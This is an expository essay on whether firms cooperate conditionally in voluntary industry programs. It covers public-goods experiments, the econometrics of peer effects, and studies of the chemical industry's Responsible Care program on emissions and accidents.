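# Do firms cooperate when their rivals do? Evidence from voluntary industry programs and its bearing on AI developers

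## Conditional cooperation, and what it would look like among firms

In a voluntary program, firms accept environmental or safety duties that the law does not impose. Such programs have spread since the 1980s. In *Motivating Without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash (2016) estimate that there are perhaps 200 state and federal environmental programs in the United States and more than 300 across the European Union. Firms in these programs agree to cut toxic releases, save energy or manage their plants more carefully, usually in return for modest rewards.

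Firms share many of the benefits of these programs, such as cleaner air or a better reputation for the industry, whether or not they contribute. A company that looks only to its own profit therefore has reason to free ride, or enjoy a common good without contributing to it. But people in laboratory experiments often show what economists call conditional cooperation, which means they contribute to a common good because others do, and to the extent that others do. If companies behaved the same way, a few early joiners could bring in the rest by example. Otherwise, a program would need another way to get firms to contribute.

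### The public-goods game

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from the linear public-goods game. In the standard version four players each receive 20 tokens, and each decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including any who put in nothing. If player *i* contributes *g_i*, the payoff is

π_i = 20 − g_i + 0.4 × (g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4)

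If all four players contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 32. If one player keeps her 20 tokens while the other three contribute in full, the project holds 60 tokens and returns 24 to each player, so the three contributors end with 24 and she ends with 44. Each token is worth 1 to her if she keeps it but only 0.4 if she contributes it, although contributing it yields 1.6 for the group as a whole. A player who cares only about her own tokens therefore contributes nothing, whatever she expects the others to do, and four such players end with 20 each instead of 32.

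Ordinary play of this game cannot show whether somebody contributes because others do, since the players choose at the same time and have to guess what the others will give. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, solved this with the strategy method, in which players write down a complete plan. Forty-four students in Zurich filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three players, from 0 to 20. They also made one ordinary contribution. A random draw then picked one member of each group whose table would count. If the other three had given 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the experimenters used that player's entry for 6. Any entry could therefore cost the player real money, and because the game ran only once, players had no reason to build a reputation. A purely selfish player should enter zero for all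 21 possible averages.

Thirteen of the 44 did that. Twenty-two, half the sample, were conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose with those of the others. Six matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, a hump-shaped schedule, and three fitted no group. The conditional cooperators tended to give a little less than the others. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and fewer than 12 percent of the group's entries exceeded what the others gave.

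The sample of 44 students was small, but studies with larger samples found much the same pattern. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested 140 people and classed 55 percent as conditional cooperators and 23 percent as free riders. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. They found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave more than a minimal amount regardless of what others did. The share of free riders seems less consistent across studies than the share of conditional cooperators. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), a set of experiments in 134 Honduran villages, inferred the types from actual play and classed 48.4 percent of participants as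 conditional cooperators and only 8.5 percent as free riders, with 40 percent in a residual group.

Some of this pattern may reflect confusion about the payoffs, because about half of people are still classified as conditional cooperators when they play the game with computers, which gain nothing from anyone's tokens. But confusion alone is hard to reconcile with another finding: most people who match others' contributions one-for-one in the standard game stop once the payoffs change so that matching no longer makes everyone better off. The 50 percent figure therefore seems a fair measure of behavior, but there is less reason to attribute all of that behavior to reciprocity, the preference to answer others' cooperation with one's own even when free riding would earn more.

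### Why contributions decay

When people play the game repeatedly, contributions usually fall. An obvious guess is that the free riders drag everyone else down, or that people grow pessimistic about each other. Fischbacher and Gächter checked both by having the same 140 people fill in the tables and also play ten rounds in groups that changed every round, stating each time what they expected the others to give. Contributions fell in all six sessions. In simulations, players who matched their expectations exactly kept contributions at their starting level, even when they formed those expectations the way the real participants had. The decline came from imperfect matching. Averaged over all participants, the tables followed roughly this line:

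contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × (average contribution of the others)

If contributions start at 8 tokens, the average in the first round, and everyone expects the others to repeat what they last did, the next contribution is about 4.4 tokens, then 2.8, then 2.1, and the series settles near 1.7. Cooperation mostly disappears even though every player in this calculation is a conditional cooperator. Real participants gave somewhat more than their tables implied, especially in the early rounds, but their contributions also fell.

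Goodwill may not be enough to sustain restraint in an industry, even if every firm is a conditional cooperator. If each firm does slightly less than it believes its rivals are doing, a voluntary program can gradually decline without any firm cheating.

The tables loosely predict behavior. Among the 140 participants, average giving in the table correlated with average giving over the ten rounds at about 0.40. The types also appear among people who manage a real commons. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) studied forest management in rural Ethiopia, and Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, list Ethiopian forest commons among the settings where the hump-shaped pattern recurs. Both the forest users and the students were individuals, not firms with shareholders and legal departments.

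Whether someone is a conditional cooperator also depends on the stakes. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) used a two-player game in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing their own. Mutual cooperation always paid each player 500 points, while betraying a cooperator paid 600 in some versions and 800 in others. The share of conditional cooperators ranged from 27 to 48 percent across eight versions, and more than 70 percent of the subjects changed strategy at least once. They reciprocated more when betrayal gained them less and when it hurt the other player more. In a second study with 64 games, only 6 percent of the second movers always answered cooperation with cooperation. When a firm follows its rivals into a cheap reporting scheme, we may therefore learn little about what it would do if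 following them meant giving up a profitable product.

### From people to firms

One argument implies that reciprocity should be rare among companies. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, expects shareholders to remove managers who spend the firm's money on the public good, or lower-cost rivals to drive their firms out of the market, though closely held companies whose owners accept lower returns may be exceptions. This probably overstates the case, since Lenox also grants that weak corporate governance leaves managers some discretion, but it puts the burden of proof on those who claim that companies reciprocate.

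Firms can also cooperate conditionally purely out of self-interest. They meet the same competitors year after year, so a selfish firm may cooperate to keep the others cooperating. The laboratory studies used a one-shot design to exclude this motive, but it is always present among firms.

What a firm can see of its rivals depends on the kind of program, and Coglianese and Nash distinguish three according to who sets the terms:

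- In an industry code, a trade association or the firms themselves write the duties. The US chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which dates from 1989, is the standard example.
- In a public program, a government agency sets the terms and invites any firm that meets them. The 33/50 program of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which asked companies to cut releases of listed toxic chemicals, worked this way.
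- In a covenant, a government and an industry or its association negotiate the duties together, usually with a target for the whole sector.

Industry codes offer the best conditions for conditional cooperation because their members are often direct competitors and know it. Members of a public program may come from unrelated industries, so it is not obvious whose example a firm would follow. A covenant with a common target makes firms more dependent on each other, since if one does less, others have to do more to meet the target.

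Many of these programs, especially industry codes, protect a public reputation that all firms in an industry share and that one firm's accident can damage. Lenox attributes this to poor information. Outsiders can rarely tell a careful chemical company from a careless one, so protests, boycotts and new laws affect the whole industry. After the 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, the share prices of other chemical companies fell too, and their own spending on safety did not protect them. A shared reputation therefore resembles the common project in the laboratory game, because every firm benefits from it, including those that contribute nothing.

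The resemblance is limited, partly because the laboratory players are identical and firms are not. A very large company may gain enough from a better industry reputation to pay for it almost alone. Lenox finds that the leading members of Responsible Care were large companies concentrated in chemicals, such as Dow and DuPont, and he thinks the program would probably have collapsed without them. The benefit may also be all-or-nothing. A legislature either passes a law or doesn't, so effort beyond what it takes to stop the law brings no further benefit there. Otsubo and colleagues simulated populations playing for all-or-nothing goods. In groups of 12, about 56 percent of players ended up hump-shaped, meaning they did their part until the others did enough and then eased off, while about 23 percent contributed unconditionally. Cooperation held at roughly 56 percent. These percentages come from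 simulated players under chosen payoffs and aren't estimates for any industry, but the simulation shows that a program can survive with a few steady contributors and many opportunists.

### Joining and performing

In a laboratory experiment, participants only decide whether to contribute, but a firm offered a voluntary program decides whether to join and then whether to do what the program asks. Lenox uses these two decisions to sort firms into four groups. Leaders join and improve, laggards join but don't improve, free riders stay out and do nothing, and a few loners stay out but improve anyway. Shirking means joining a program without doing what it asks, as laggards do.

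The EPA's Performance Track shows that joining a program is poor evidence that a firm will keep its commitments. The agency presented it as a club for environmental leaders and promised members a low priority for routine inspections. According to Coglianese and Nash, the agency's inspector general found that some members had more violations and toxic releases than their sector's average, and that many had not met their commitments. Improvement among members doesn't prove much either, because firms that join differ beforehand from firms that don't. Given this selection, the useful comparison is between members and similar firms outside the program. Participation is substantive if members improve more than those firms and symbolic if they don't.

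One possible reason firms join is reciprocity. On this account, a firm joins because comparable firms have joined and are doing their part, and its managers would feel they were taking advantage of those firms by staying out.

Poor performers may also join to protect themselves. Membership can serve as evidence of diligence in a lawsuit, and it lets a dirty firm benefit from the reputation of cleaner ones. This works only where nobody checks members' performance. *Calling all volunteers* (2020), a survey of industry self-regulation, concludes that monitoring and enforcement make free riding by participants less likely and that most programs fall short on both.

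Government gives firms two more motives. One is regulatory relief, which means fewer inspections, softer enforcement or easier permits for participants. The other is regulatory preemption, which means acting voluntarily to keep a law or tax from being adopted. Relief goes to the individual member, whereas the absence of a law benefits every firm in the industry. Preemption is therefore itself a common good, open to free riding. It motivates a selfish firm only if that firm thinks the effort might fail without its help, a condition made explicit in models of a threat against a whole sector. Coglianese and Nash find that firms in voluntary programs tend to be larger, to release more toxic substances and to face more regulation than non-participants, which fits either motive as well as the search for cover.

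Finally, joining may simply be profitable. A product label can win customers, and meetings with other members can teach a firm cheaper ways to cut waste. In the studies that Coglianese and Nash review, participants spend more on advertising, and their managers often already care about environmental performance. The gains cannot be large for most companies, or more of them would join. Performance Track had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. The programs with the best rewards also tend to have the most demanding entry rules, which partly explains the low membership.

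Each explanation leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | Who joins | When they join | How members perform | What happens when others leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Firms that can see comparable rivals contributing | After rivals commit, and more readily as more of them do | Better than comparable non-members, but somewhat below what they think other members do | Remaining members cut their effort or leave, even if their own costs and benefits have not changed |
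| Shirking under cover of membership | Poor performers with a liability or an image problem | Once better firms have given the program a good name | No better than comparable non-members, perhaps worse | They stay while the name still protects them, and lose interest if the leaders go |
| Regulatory relief or preemption | Large, polluting or heavily regulated firms | When a law, tax or wave of inspections threatens | Well enough to satisfy the regulator or head off the law | Under relief, little changes while the regulator keeps its side. Under preemption, effort stops if those left can no longer prevent the law |
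| Private gain or learning | Firms with attentive customers, savings to find or committed managers | When it suits their own costs and markets | Better where improvement pays for itself, including improvements they would have made anyway | Little changes, unless the label loses its value or there is nobody left to learn from |

A firm can have several of these motives at once, and some columns are more useful than others for telling them apart. Timing is the least useful. Firms in one industry face the same regulators and press coverage, so a rush to join after a market leader signs up may be a shared response to those pressures rather than reciprocity. Performance rules out more, because members who do no better than comparable outsiders are not cooperating, either conditionally or unconditionally.

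Departures from a program provide the best evidence of reciprocity. If a firm's customers, costs and regulator haven't changed but it cuts back because comparable firms have left, reciprocity is the natural explanation. Preemption can also explain the cutback, because a program that is losing members may no longer be able to prevent a law. The clearest evidence would come from a program that members left when no law was in prospect before or after.

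## Telling a response to peers from a response to shared pressure

Many firms in an industry can join a voluntary program without paying attention to one another. Suppose two industries have 100 firms each, and each firm decides without knowing what the others have chosen. In the first industry, a strict regulator puts pressure on firms outside the program, and 70 firms join. In the second, the regulator is lax, and 20 join.

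Now suppose a researcher who knows nothing about the regulators regresses each firm's choice (1 for joining, 0 for staying out) on the share of the other 99 firms in its industry that joined. Both the average choice and that share are about 0.70 in the first industry and about 0.20 in the second. The fitted line has a slope of about 0.97, which seems to mean that a firm becomes almost 10 percentage points more likely to join when the share of its peers that join rises by 10 points, even though the true effect is zero. Adding hundreds of industries under regulators of varying strictness wouldn't correct the error, because the slope would stay close to 1 and would only look more precise.

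### Why members of a group behave alike

The economist Charles Manski drew the standard distinctions in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). Members of a group may behave alike for three reasons, which Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, defines roughly as follows:

- With an endogenous effect, one member's behavior depends on the behavior of the group. A chemical company cuts its emissions because its rivals have cut theirs. This is what "peer effect" means here.
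- With a contextual effect, one member's behavior depends on the group's characteristics. A small company might spend more on safety because its rivals are large, whatever those rivals actually spend.
- With correlated effects, members behave alike because they are similar to begin with or face the same institutions. The two regulators in the example produce a correlated effect and nothing else.

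The distinction matters when designing a program. If firms react to each other's behavior, a government that persuades a few to do more will also get some extra effort from the rest, which in turn encourages the first few. Contextual and correlated effects produce no such feedback.

### The reflection problem

Most research on peer effects starts from the linear-in-means model. For firm *i* in a given industry,

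y_i = α + βȳ + γx_i + δx̄ + ε_i

Here y_i is the firm's effort, such as its spending on safety, and ȳ is the average effort in its industry. The firm's size, or some other characteristic, is x_i, and x̄ is the industry average. The peer effect is β, the contextual effect is δ, and ε_i covers everything else about the firm. We assume for now that there is no shared pressure.

The trouble is that ȳ consists of the very choices the equation is supposed to explain. Averaging both sides over a large industry, where the individual ε_i cancel out, gives

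ȳ = α + βȳ + (γ + δ)x̄

If β is below 1, this can be solved for the average:

ȳ = [α + (γ + δ)x̄] / (1 − β)

So average effort depends only on average size, and contains no separate information. Putting this expression back into the first equation gives

y_i = α/(1 − β) + γx_i + [(βγ + δ)/(1 − β)]x̄ + ε_i

A regression can estimate three numbers from this: the constant, the coefficient on the firm's own size and the coefficient on average size. But the model has four unknowns. The coefficient on average size mixes β with δ, and no amount of data on firms' behavior will separate them.

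Suppose the researcher estimates a constant of 2, a coefficient of 1 on own size and a coefficient of 0.5 on average size. At least three different industries would produce exactly these numbers.

| What is going on | α | β | γ | δ | Shared pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms respond to their rivals' effort | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Firms respond to their rivals' size | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | None |
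| Regulators press harder on industries with large firms | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 × x̄ |

If a subsidy directly added one unit to every firm's effort, average effort would rise by 1.5 units in the first case, because firms would also respond to each other, and by 1 unit in the other two.

Manski calls this the reflection problem, because it is like watching a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously and trying to work out which causes the other to move. Assuming that contextual effects and shared pressure are both absent isn't enough to solve it. Manski (1991) showed, in the working-paper version of the 1993 article, that the characteristics that drive behavior must also be moderately related to the ones that define the groups. If every firm in an industry has the same x, a firm's own x can't be distinguished from the industry average. If average x is the same in every industry,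 average effort is too, which leaves no variation to learn from.

The researcher also has to know which firms count as peers. This is a serious problem for a program with members from many industries, because almost any guess will produce a regression result that looks like peer influence. If the group average includes the firm itself, regressing individual behavior on that average gives a slope of exactly 1 for any grouping whose averages differ. Even grouping companies by the first letter of their names could make them appear to follow one another. The slope in the 70/20 example is 0.97 rather than 1 only because the average leaves out the firm itself.

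### What the remedies assume

Researchers can use peers' choices last year to explain a firm's choice this year, since this year's choice can't have influenced last year's. Manski accepts that this works if the researcher knows in advance how long firms take to react, which is a demanding condition. The method also can't separate peer influence from pressure that persists. If the firms in the 70/20 example choose afresh next year under the same regulators, last year's shares will predict their choices just as well. If a regulator visited large firms first and small ones a year later, the small firms would appear to be following the large ones.

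Fixed effects for industry and year account for some shared pressure. An industry effect removes whatever stays constant in an industry, such as a permanently strict regulator, and a year effect removes whatever affects all industries at once. Neither removes pressure that rises in one industry in one year, as it does after a chemical accident or when a legislature takes up a bill about one product. Industries are most likely to start voluntary programs at these times, so I would put little weight on these fixed effects alone.

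Industry effects can also create a bias. Suppose the researcher adds them to the single year of data in the 70/20 example. Within the first industry, a firm that joined has 69 joiners among its 99 peers, and a firm that stayed out has 70. Joining therefore goes with a peer share that is 1/99 lower, and the slope becomes −99, even though no firm is reacting to any other. Caeyers and Fafchamps, in *Exclusion Bias in the Estimation of Peer Effects*, study this downward bias, which arises because a firm can't be its own peer. They offer a correction that needs no outside source of variation, but it works only if the shared pressure takes certain forms.

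Another approach uses the fact that firms often have different rivals. Suppose company A watches B, and B watches C, but A doesn't watch C. If C is unusually large and this affects what C does, the effect may reach B and then A. C's size can then serve as an instrument, a variable that affects B's behavior and can affect A's only through B's. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2009), in *Identification of peer effects through social networks*, worked out when this succeeds. They write the network as a matrix G that averages over each firm's peers, so that G² averages over the peers of its peers. When everyone in an industry watches everyone else and the averages include the firm itself, G² equals G and the peers of peers provide no new information. The researcher can recover β and δ separately when G, G² and I (which leaves each firm's own value unchanged) are linearly independent, and a single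 chain like the one from A to C is enough to make them so.

If a shock is common to the whole network, the researcher first has to subtract it out, and the condition becomes stricter. The stricter condition is met if at least one pair of firms is three or more links apart. The method fails in a star network, where all the other firms are linked to one central firm and not to each other. This could be a problem for studying an industry in which small companies mostly watch one dominant company.

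Bramoullé and colleagues tried the method on American secondary-school students who had named their best friends, and found that friends' recreational activities increased a student's own. But the method assumes that the researcher knows the network and that unobserved traits don't determine both the links and the behavior. If popular students befriend each other and also join more clubs, the estimate is wrong. The same error would occur if environmentally minded managers watched other environmentally minded firms. When firms in an industry share a reputation, characteristics of C that make accidents more likely are also poor instruments, because they can affect A directly.

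Outside shocks that hit only some peers give more convincing evidence. In their survey *Peer Effects in Networks*, Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin list random peers and random shocks among the main ways of dealing with correlated effects. Nobody assigns companies to industries at random, but a state might offer grants to local firms that join a program. If firms elsewhere then join more often when more of their rivals are eligible, peer influence is a good explanation. This assumes that the grant affects firms elsewhere only through their rivals' participation. The assumption fails if the money lets those rivals cut prices, or if managers elsewhere conclude that their own state will offer a grant next.

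Researchers can also compare firms that share peers but face different regulators. Suppose ten firms in the strictly regulated industry instead operate under the lax regulator. If only two of the ten join although most of their rivals have, the regulator probably explains the gap between the industries. If six join, something besides the regulator is influencing them, perhaps their peers or national press coverage. The comparison assumes that firms haven't moved to the lax jurisdiction because they dislike such programs, and that managers there don't fear that strict regulation will spread. In a related result, Cohen-Cole (2004) shows formally that the reflection problem can be solved when people respond to more than one reference group. This helps to separate endogenous from contextual effects, but it doesn't by itself distinguish peer influence from shared pressure.

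What researchers find seems to depend heavily on their method. In *The Perils of Peer Effects* (2014), the economist Joshua Angrist argues that the most compelling designs change the characteristics of a person's peers independently of the person's own. He reports that studies with such designs have mostly found few socially significant effects. When a study of firms reports a large peer effect without a comparably strong design, shared pressure should be the first explanation to consider.

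### Why a peer effect need not be reciprocity

Even if a study gets past all these problems and shows that firms join because their rivals join, Manski thinks this would not accomplish very much, because an endogenous effect can work through what people want, what they expect or what they are able to do. According to the survey by Bramoullé and colleagues, network data usually make it possible to measure peer effects if there are no correlated effects, but generally not to identify the motives behind them.

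Learning, rather than reciprocity, may explain why a firm joins a program after its rivals do. Managers who see a competitor join may conclude that the program costs less than they had thought. Manski points out that new information can change or even eliminate this kind of imitation, but should not affect people who simply prefer to act as others do. So if the early members published their costs and other firms then stopped following their rivals' decisions, those firms had probably been learning from their rivals.

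A firm may also join to avoid standing out, since journalists and inspectors are more likely to ask why it hasn't joined when 90 percent of its industry has than when 10 percent has. Or it may need the program's label to compete for customers once its rivals have it. A firm can have either motive without wanting to do its fair share.

The hardest case is a threat that depends on how many firms join. Suppose a legislature will drop a bill if at least 60 of 100 firms join a program. The law would cost each firm $5 million, and joining costs $1 million. A selfish firm that expects 40 others to join stays out, because the law will pass anyway. If it expects 59 others, it joins and saves $4 million. If it expects 75, it stays out, because the bill will be dropped anyway. When the firm isn't sure, it joins if it thinks its membership has more than a one in five chance of being decisive. As membership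 approaches 60, that chance tends to rise, and more firms join because others have joined. A researcher would correctly find a causal peer effect, even though every firm cared only about its own profit.

A better way to find reciprocity is to look at what members do after bad news about each other. Suppose a trade association's confidential audit shows members that several of them have been skipping expensive safety work. Nobody leaves the program, customers and regulators don't find out, and no new law is expected. A company that had been doing all the work then cuts back. It already knew what the work cost, so it probably hasn't learned much about that, and its public standing and the value of its label haven't changed. Reciprocity is therefore the natural explanation, as with departures from a program.

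Two selfish explanations would remain. The company may have learned from the audit that shirkers go unpunished, so the test works only if the company still expects to be punished for its own shirking. The company may also have contributed to keep its rivals contributing, and given up when that failed. This second motive disappears when there is no future cooperation to protect. The most persuasive case would therefore be a company that was still making a costly effort in the final year of a program and stopped when it learned that its peers had shirked.

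Such clear cases will be rare. Manski recommends controlled experiments and direct questions about what people want and expect, although many economists distrust the answers to such questions. A researcher could give managers a table like the contribution table from the Zurich experiment and ask how much they would spend on safety at each level of spending by their rivals. Unlike the students' entries, the managers' answers would cost them nothing, and they would have good reason to sound public-spirited.

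## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care ought to suit firms that cooperate when their rivals do, because its members compete directly, meet regularly and share a reputation. Researchers can compare the toxic releases of members' plants with those of similar plants outside the program, because chemical plants in the United States have had to report their releases to the EPA since 1987.

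### How the program began

Chemical companies were losing the public's trust well before Responsible Care started. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* cites polls in which favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, while unfavorable opinion rose from 40 to 58 percent. Bhopal was the best known of several accidents behind this decline, and the large companies concluded that they could do little about the decline on their own.

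In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care and required all of its roughly 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output, to take part. Trade associations have good reason not to regulate their members, since a firm can resign and still get many of the benefits of the association's lobbying. According to Nash, the only associations that have regulated their members are in industries that citizens and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

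Most of the first participants in Responsible Care never made a separate decision to join, because they already belonged to the association. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, count 126 firms from their sample in the association in 1988, before the program existed, and only 142 in 2001. A member could quit the program only by leaving the association, which meant losing its lobbying and publicity. The founding membership is therefore very weak evidence of whether firms join because their rivals do.

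### What members had to do

Members accepted ten guiding principles, such as reporting hazards promptly and making safety a priority when planning new products. They also accepted six codes covering pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, product stewardship, and community awareness and emergency response. Together the codes listed more than 100 management practices.

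The codes specified what firms had to organize but set no performance levels. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could satisfy it by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association promised that companies could move at their own pace as long as they reported continued progress.

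The association's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the program, but it expelled nobody for this in its first decade. Antitrust law limits the penalties competitors can impose on each other. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied mainly on embarrassment. Executives met often, and leading firms could use the meetings to find the lagging ones and press them to improve.

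A conditional cooperator needs to know what the others are doing, and Responsible Care gave its members limited information about this. An executive could hear at a meeting that a rival had put most of the practices in place without learning whether the rival's emissions had fallen. He could have looked up the emissions in the EPA's database, but the raw figures are a poor measure of effort because plants differ so much in size and in what they make. King and Lenox had to account for these differences before they could compare firms.

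### Comparing members with other chemical firms

King and Lenox used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but the members were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

A pound of arsenic is far more dangerous than a pound of isopropyl alcohol, so the first step weights each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. The weight is 1 divided by the number of pounds that a company can spill before emergency rules apply. That limit is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. A facility's total emissions in year *t* are

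E_it = Σ_c w_c × e_cit

where e_cit is the number of pounds of chemical *c* released by facility *i*, and w_c is the weight.

The second step predicts what a facility of a given size should emit. For every narrow branch of the industry and every year, King and Lenox fitted the curve

E*_it = α_jt + β_1jt × s_it + β_2jt × s_it²

where s_it is the facility's size, estimated from its number of employees, and *j* is its branch. Relative emissions are the gap between actual and predicted emissions, E_it − E*_it, put on a standard scale. A positive number means that the facility is dirtier than others of its size and kind.

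In the third step, a firm's score is the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by each facility's share of the firm's production. If a facility with three quarters of a firm's production scores 1 and a facility with the remaining quarter scores −1, the firm scores 0.5. The firm's improvement is the fall in its score from one year to the next.

Companies that belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 were larger than non-members, more concentrated in chemicals and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known they were by asking business students at New York University whether they recognized each company's name or brands. Members were also dirtier, both because they worked in dirtier branches of the industry and because they emitted more than others in the same branch. Members therefore seem to have belonged for at least two different reasons, some to protect a valuable name and others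 to deflect criticism of their emissions.

Membership did not seem to make firms cleaner. In the main models, members improved more slowly than comparable non-members between 1990 and 1996, by 0.045 points a year on the relative scale, or about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. King and Lenox then added fixed effects for each firm or facility, and separately compared absolute emissions before and after 1990. The table gives the difference between members and non-members, with standard errors in brackets. Negative numbers mean members did worse.

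| What King and Lenox compared | Main model | With fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in relative emissions, by firm | −0.045 (0.014) | −0.070 (0.040) |
| Yearly improvement in relative emissions, by facility | −0.021 (0.008) | −0.009 (0.021) |
| Change after 1990 in the yearly improvement in absolute emissions, by firm | −0.091 (0.038) | −0.108 (0.053) |
| Change after 1990 in the yearly improvement in absolute emissions, by facility | −0.074 (0.024) | −0.086 (0.026) |

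With fixed effects, the results for relative emissions are no longer statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that the program was harmless. The estimate for firms grows in magnitude, from −0.045 to −0.070, and loses significance only because the standard error nearly triples. The fixed-effects estimate depends entirely on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, since firms that were members throughout contribute nothing to it. Joining late or leaving early made no clear difference, but the test can't measure the program's effect on its founding members.

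The results don't exclude a small benefit either. For facilities, the 95 percent range with fixed effects runs from about −0.05 to +0.03. King and Lenox seem right to conclude that one should hesitate to say the program slowed its members' improvement, but can be more confident that it didn't speed it up.

The results for absolute emissions are harder to dismiss, because they remain significant with fixed effects and draw on data from the long-standing members. After 1990 the average non-member cut its emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members sped up by only 1 or 2 points. The pattern is milder at the facility level, where members' plants also sped up, but by less than non-members' plants. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps because activists and regulators turned their attention to firms without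 the label. If so, shirking by members doesn't explain the whole gap. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade.

None of this shows whether members reacted to each other. The average would be the same whether some members planned from the start to do nothing or were willing to do their part and eased off when they saw how little other members did.

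The method would also have missed a peer effect that reached a whole branch of the industry, members and non-members alike. If one company cut its emissions and every other plant in its branch followed in proportion, the branch's predicted emissions would fall as well, and no plant's relative score would change.

### Correcting for who joins

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought that simply comparing members with non-members could mislead in either direction. The program would look less effective than it was if firms joined because they found pollution hard to cut and wanted advice, and more effective if they joined because they were going to clean up anyway. They also distrusted the production figures that King and Lenox had used to estimate facilities' size in earlier years, because a plant whose output fell by 20 percent might report a ratio of 0.8, 8 or 80.

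Raw trends can make the program look much more effective than it was. In the sample from Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year among members between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6 percent among non-members. But members started with much higher pollution and differed from non-members in size and type of business.

Their remedy relies on the fact that companies join as a whole, while pollution happens at each plant. Suppose regulators in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care would then require less extra work from Dow, so Dow becomes more likely to join. Its plant in Louisiana then belongs to a member company for a reason unrelated to Louisiana. The researchers therefore use the characteristics of a company's other plants as instruments, to isolate the part of membership that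 doesn't come from the plant itself. This works only if Dow learns nothing from the New Jersey cleanup that it can use in Louisiana, which is an odd assumption because Responsible Care was supposed to spread know-how even between rival firms.

About a quarter of the plants in the sample belonged to owners with no other plants. To include them, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other instruments, including whether the owner belonged to the trade association before 1989 and the share of other plants in the same branch of the industry that participated. The instruments passed the usual statistical tests, though passing doesn't prove that an instrument is good.

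The working paper, which covered 2,735 plants, estimated that members polluted slightly more per employee, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 percent range ran from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. Members did significantly worse, by 7 to 9 percent, only in versions of the model that let the effect change over time. The paper published in 2013 found a larger effect. It covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and estimates that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to equivalent plants of non-members. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so on this estimate membership offset roughly four years of that decline.

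The estimated effect went from insignificant to 15.9 percent between versions of the study, so its size isn't known very precisely. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average, which agrees with King and Lenox, who used a different method.

The working paper also has the closest evidence of a peer effect in this literature. A plant in a branch where participation was one standard deviation above the mean was 20 percent more likely to belong to a member company. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger say this could come from pressure to join or from features of the branch that make the program attractive, the same ambiguity as in the 70/20 example. Part of the association may also be mechanical. They excluded the plant itself when they calculated the branch's participation, but apparently not its owner's other plants, which have the same membership by definition.

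That share is a valid instrument only if other plants' participation affects a plant's pollution solely by drawing its owner into the program. The full-sample estimates therefore assume that managers did not also work harder because they saw rivals taking part, although conditional cooperation predicts that they would.

### Accidents

The same two economists found a much more favorable result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3 percent reduction. For accidents tied to process safety or to violations that the codes covered, the estimated reduction was 85.9 percent.

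*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's study, reports raw rates of 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year among members and 1.12 among non-members, counting accidents that killed at least one person or put three in the hospital. Membership is associated with fewer accidents only after a correction for selection. The instrument for this correction is the share of a firm's toxic releases that consists of hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules already required firms to control these pollutants, which made the program's pollution code cheaper to accept, but the controls treat waste air and should do little to prevent explosions or falls.

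There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The main estimates rest on 304 accidents and are significant only at the 10 percent level. The model also implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 a year without the program, almost four times non-members' actual rate. For the narrower class of accidents, it implies a rate of 6.70. Both numbers can't be right, because the broader class includes the narrower one. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. This smaller estimate looks more believable, although matching can't correct for unrecorded differences between the plants.

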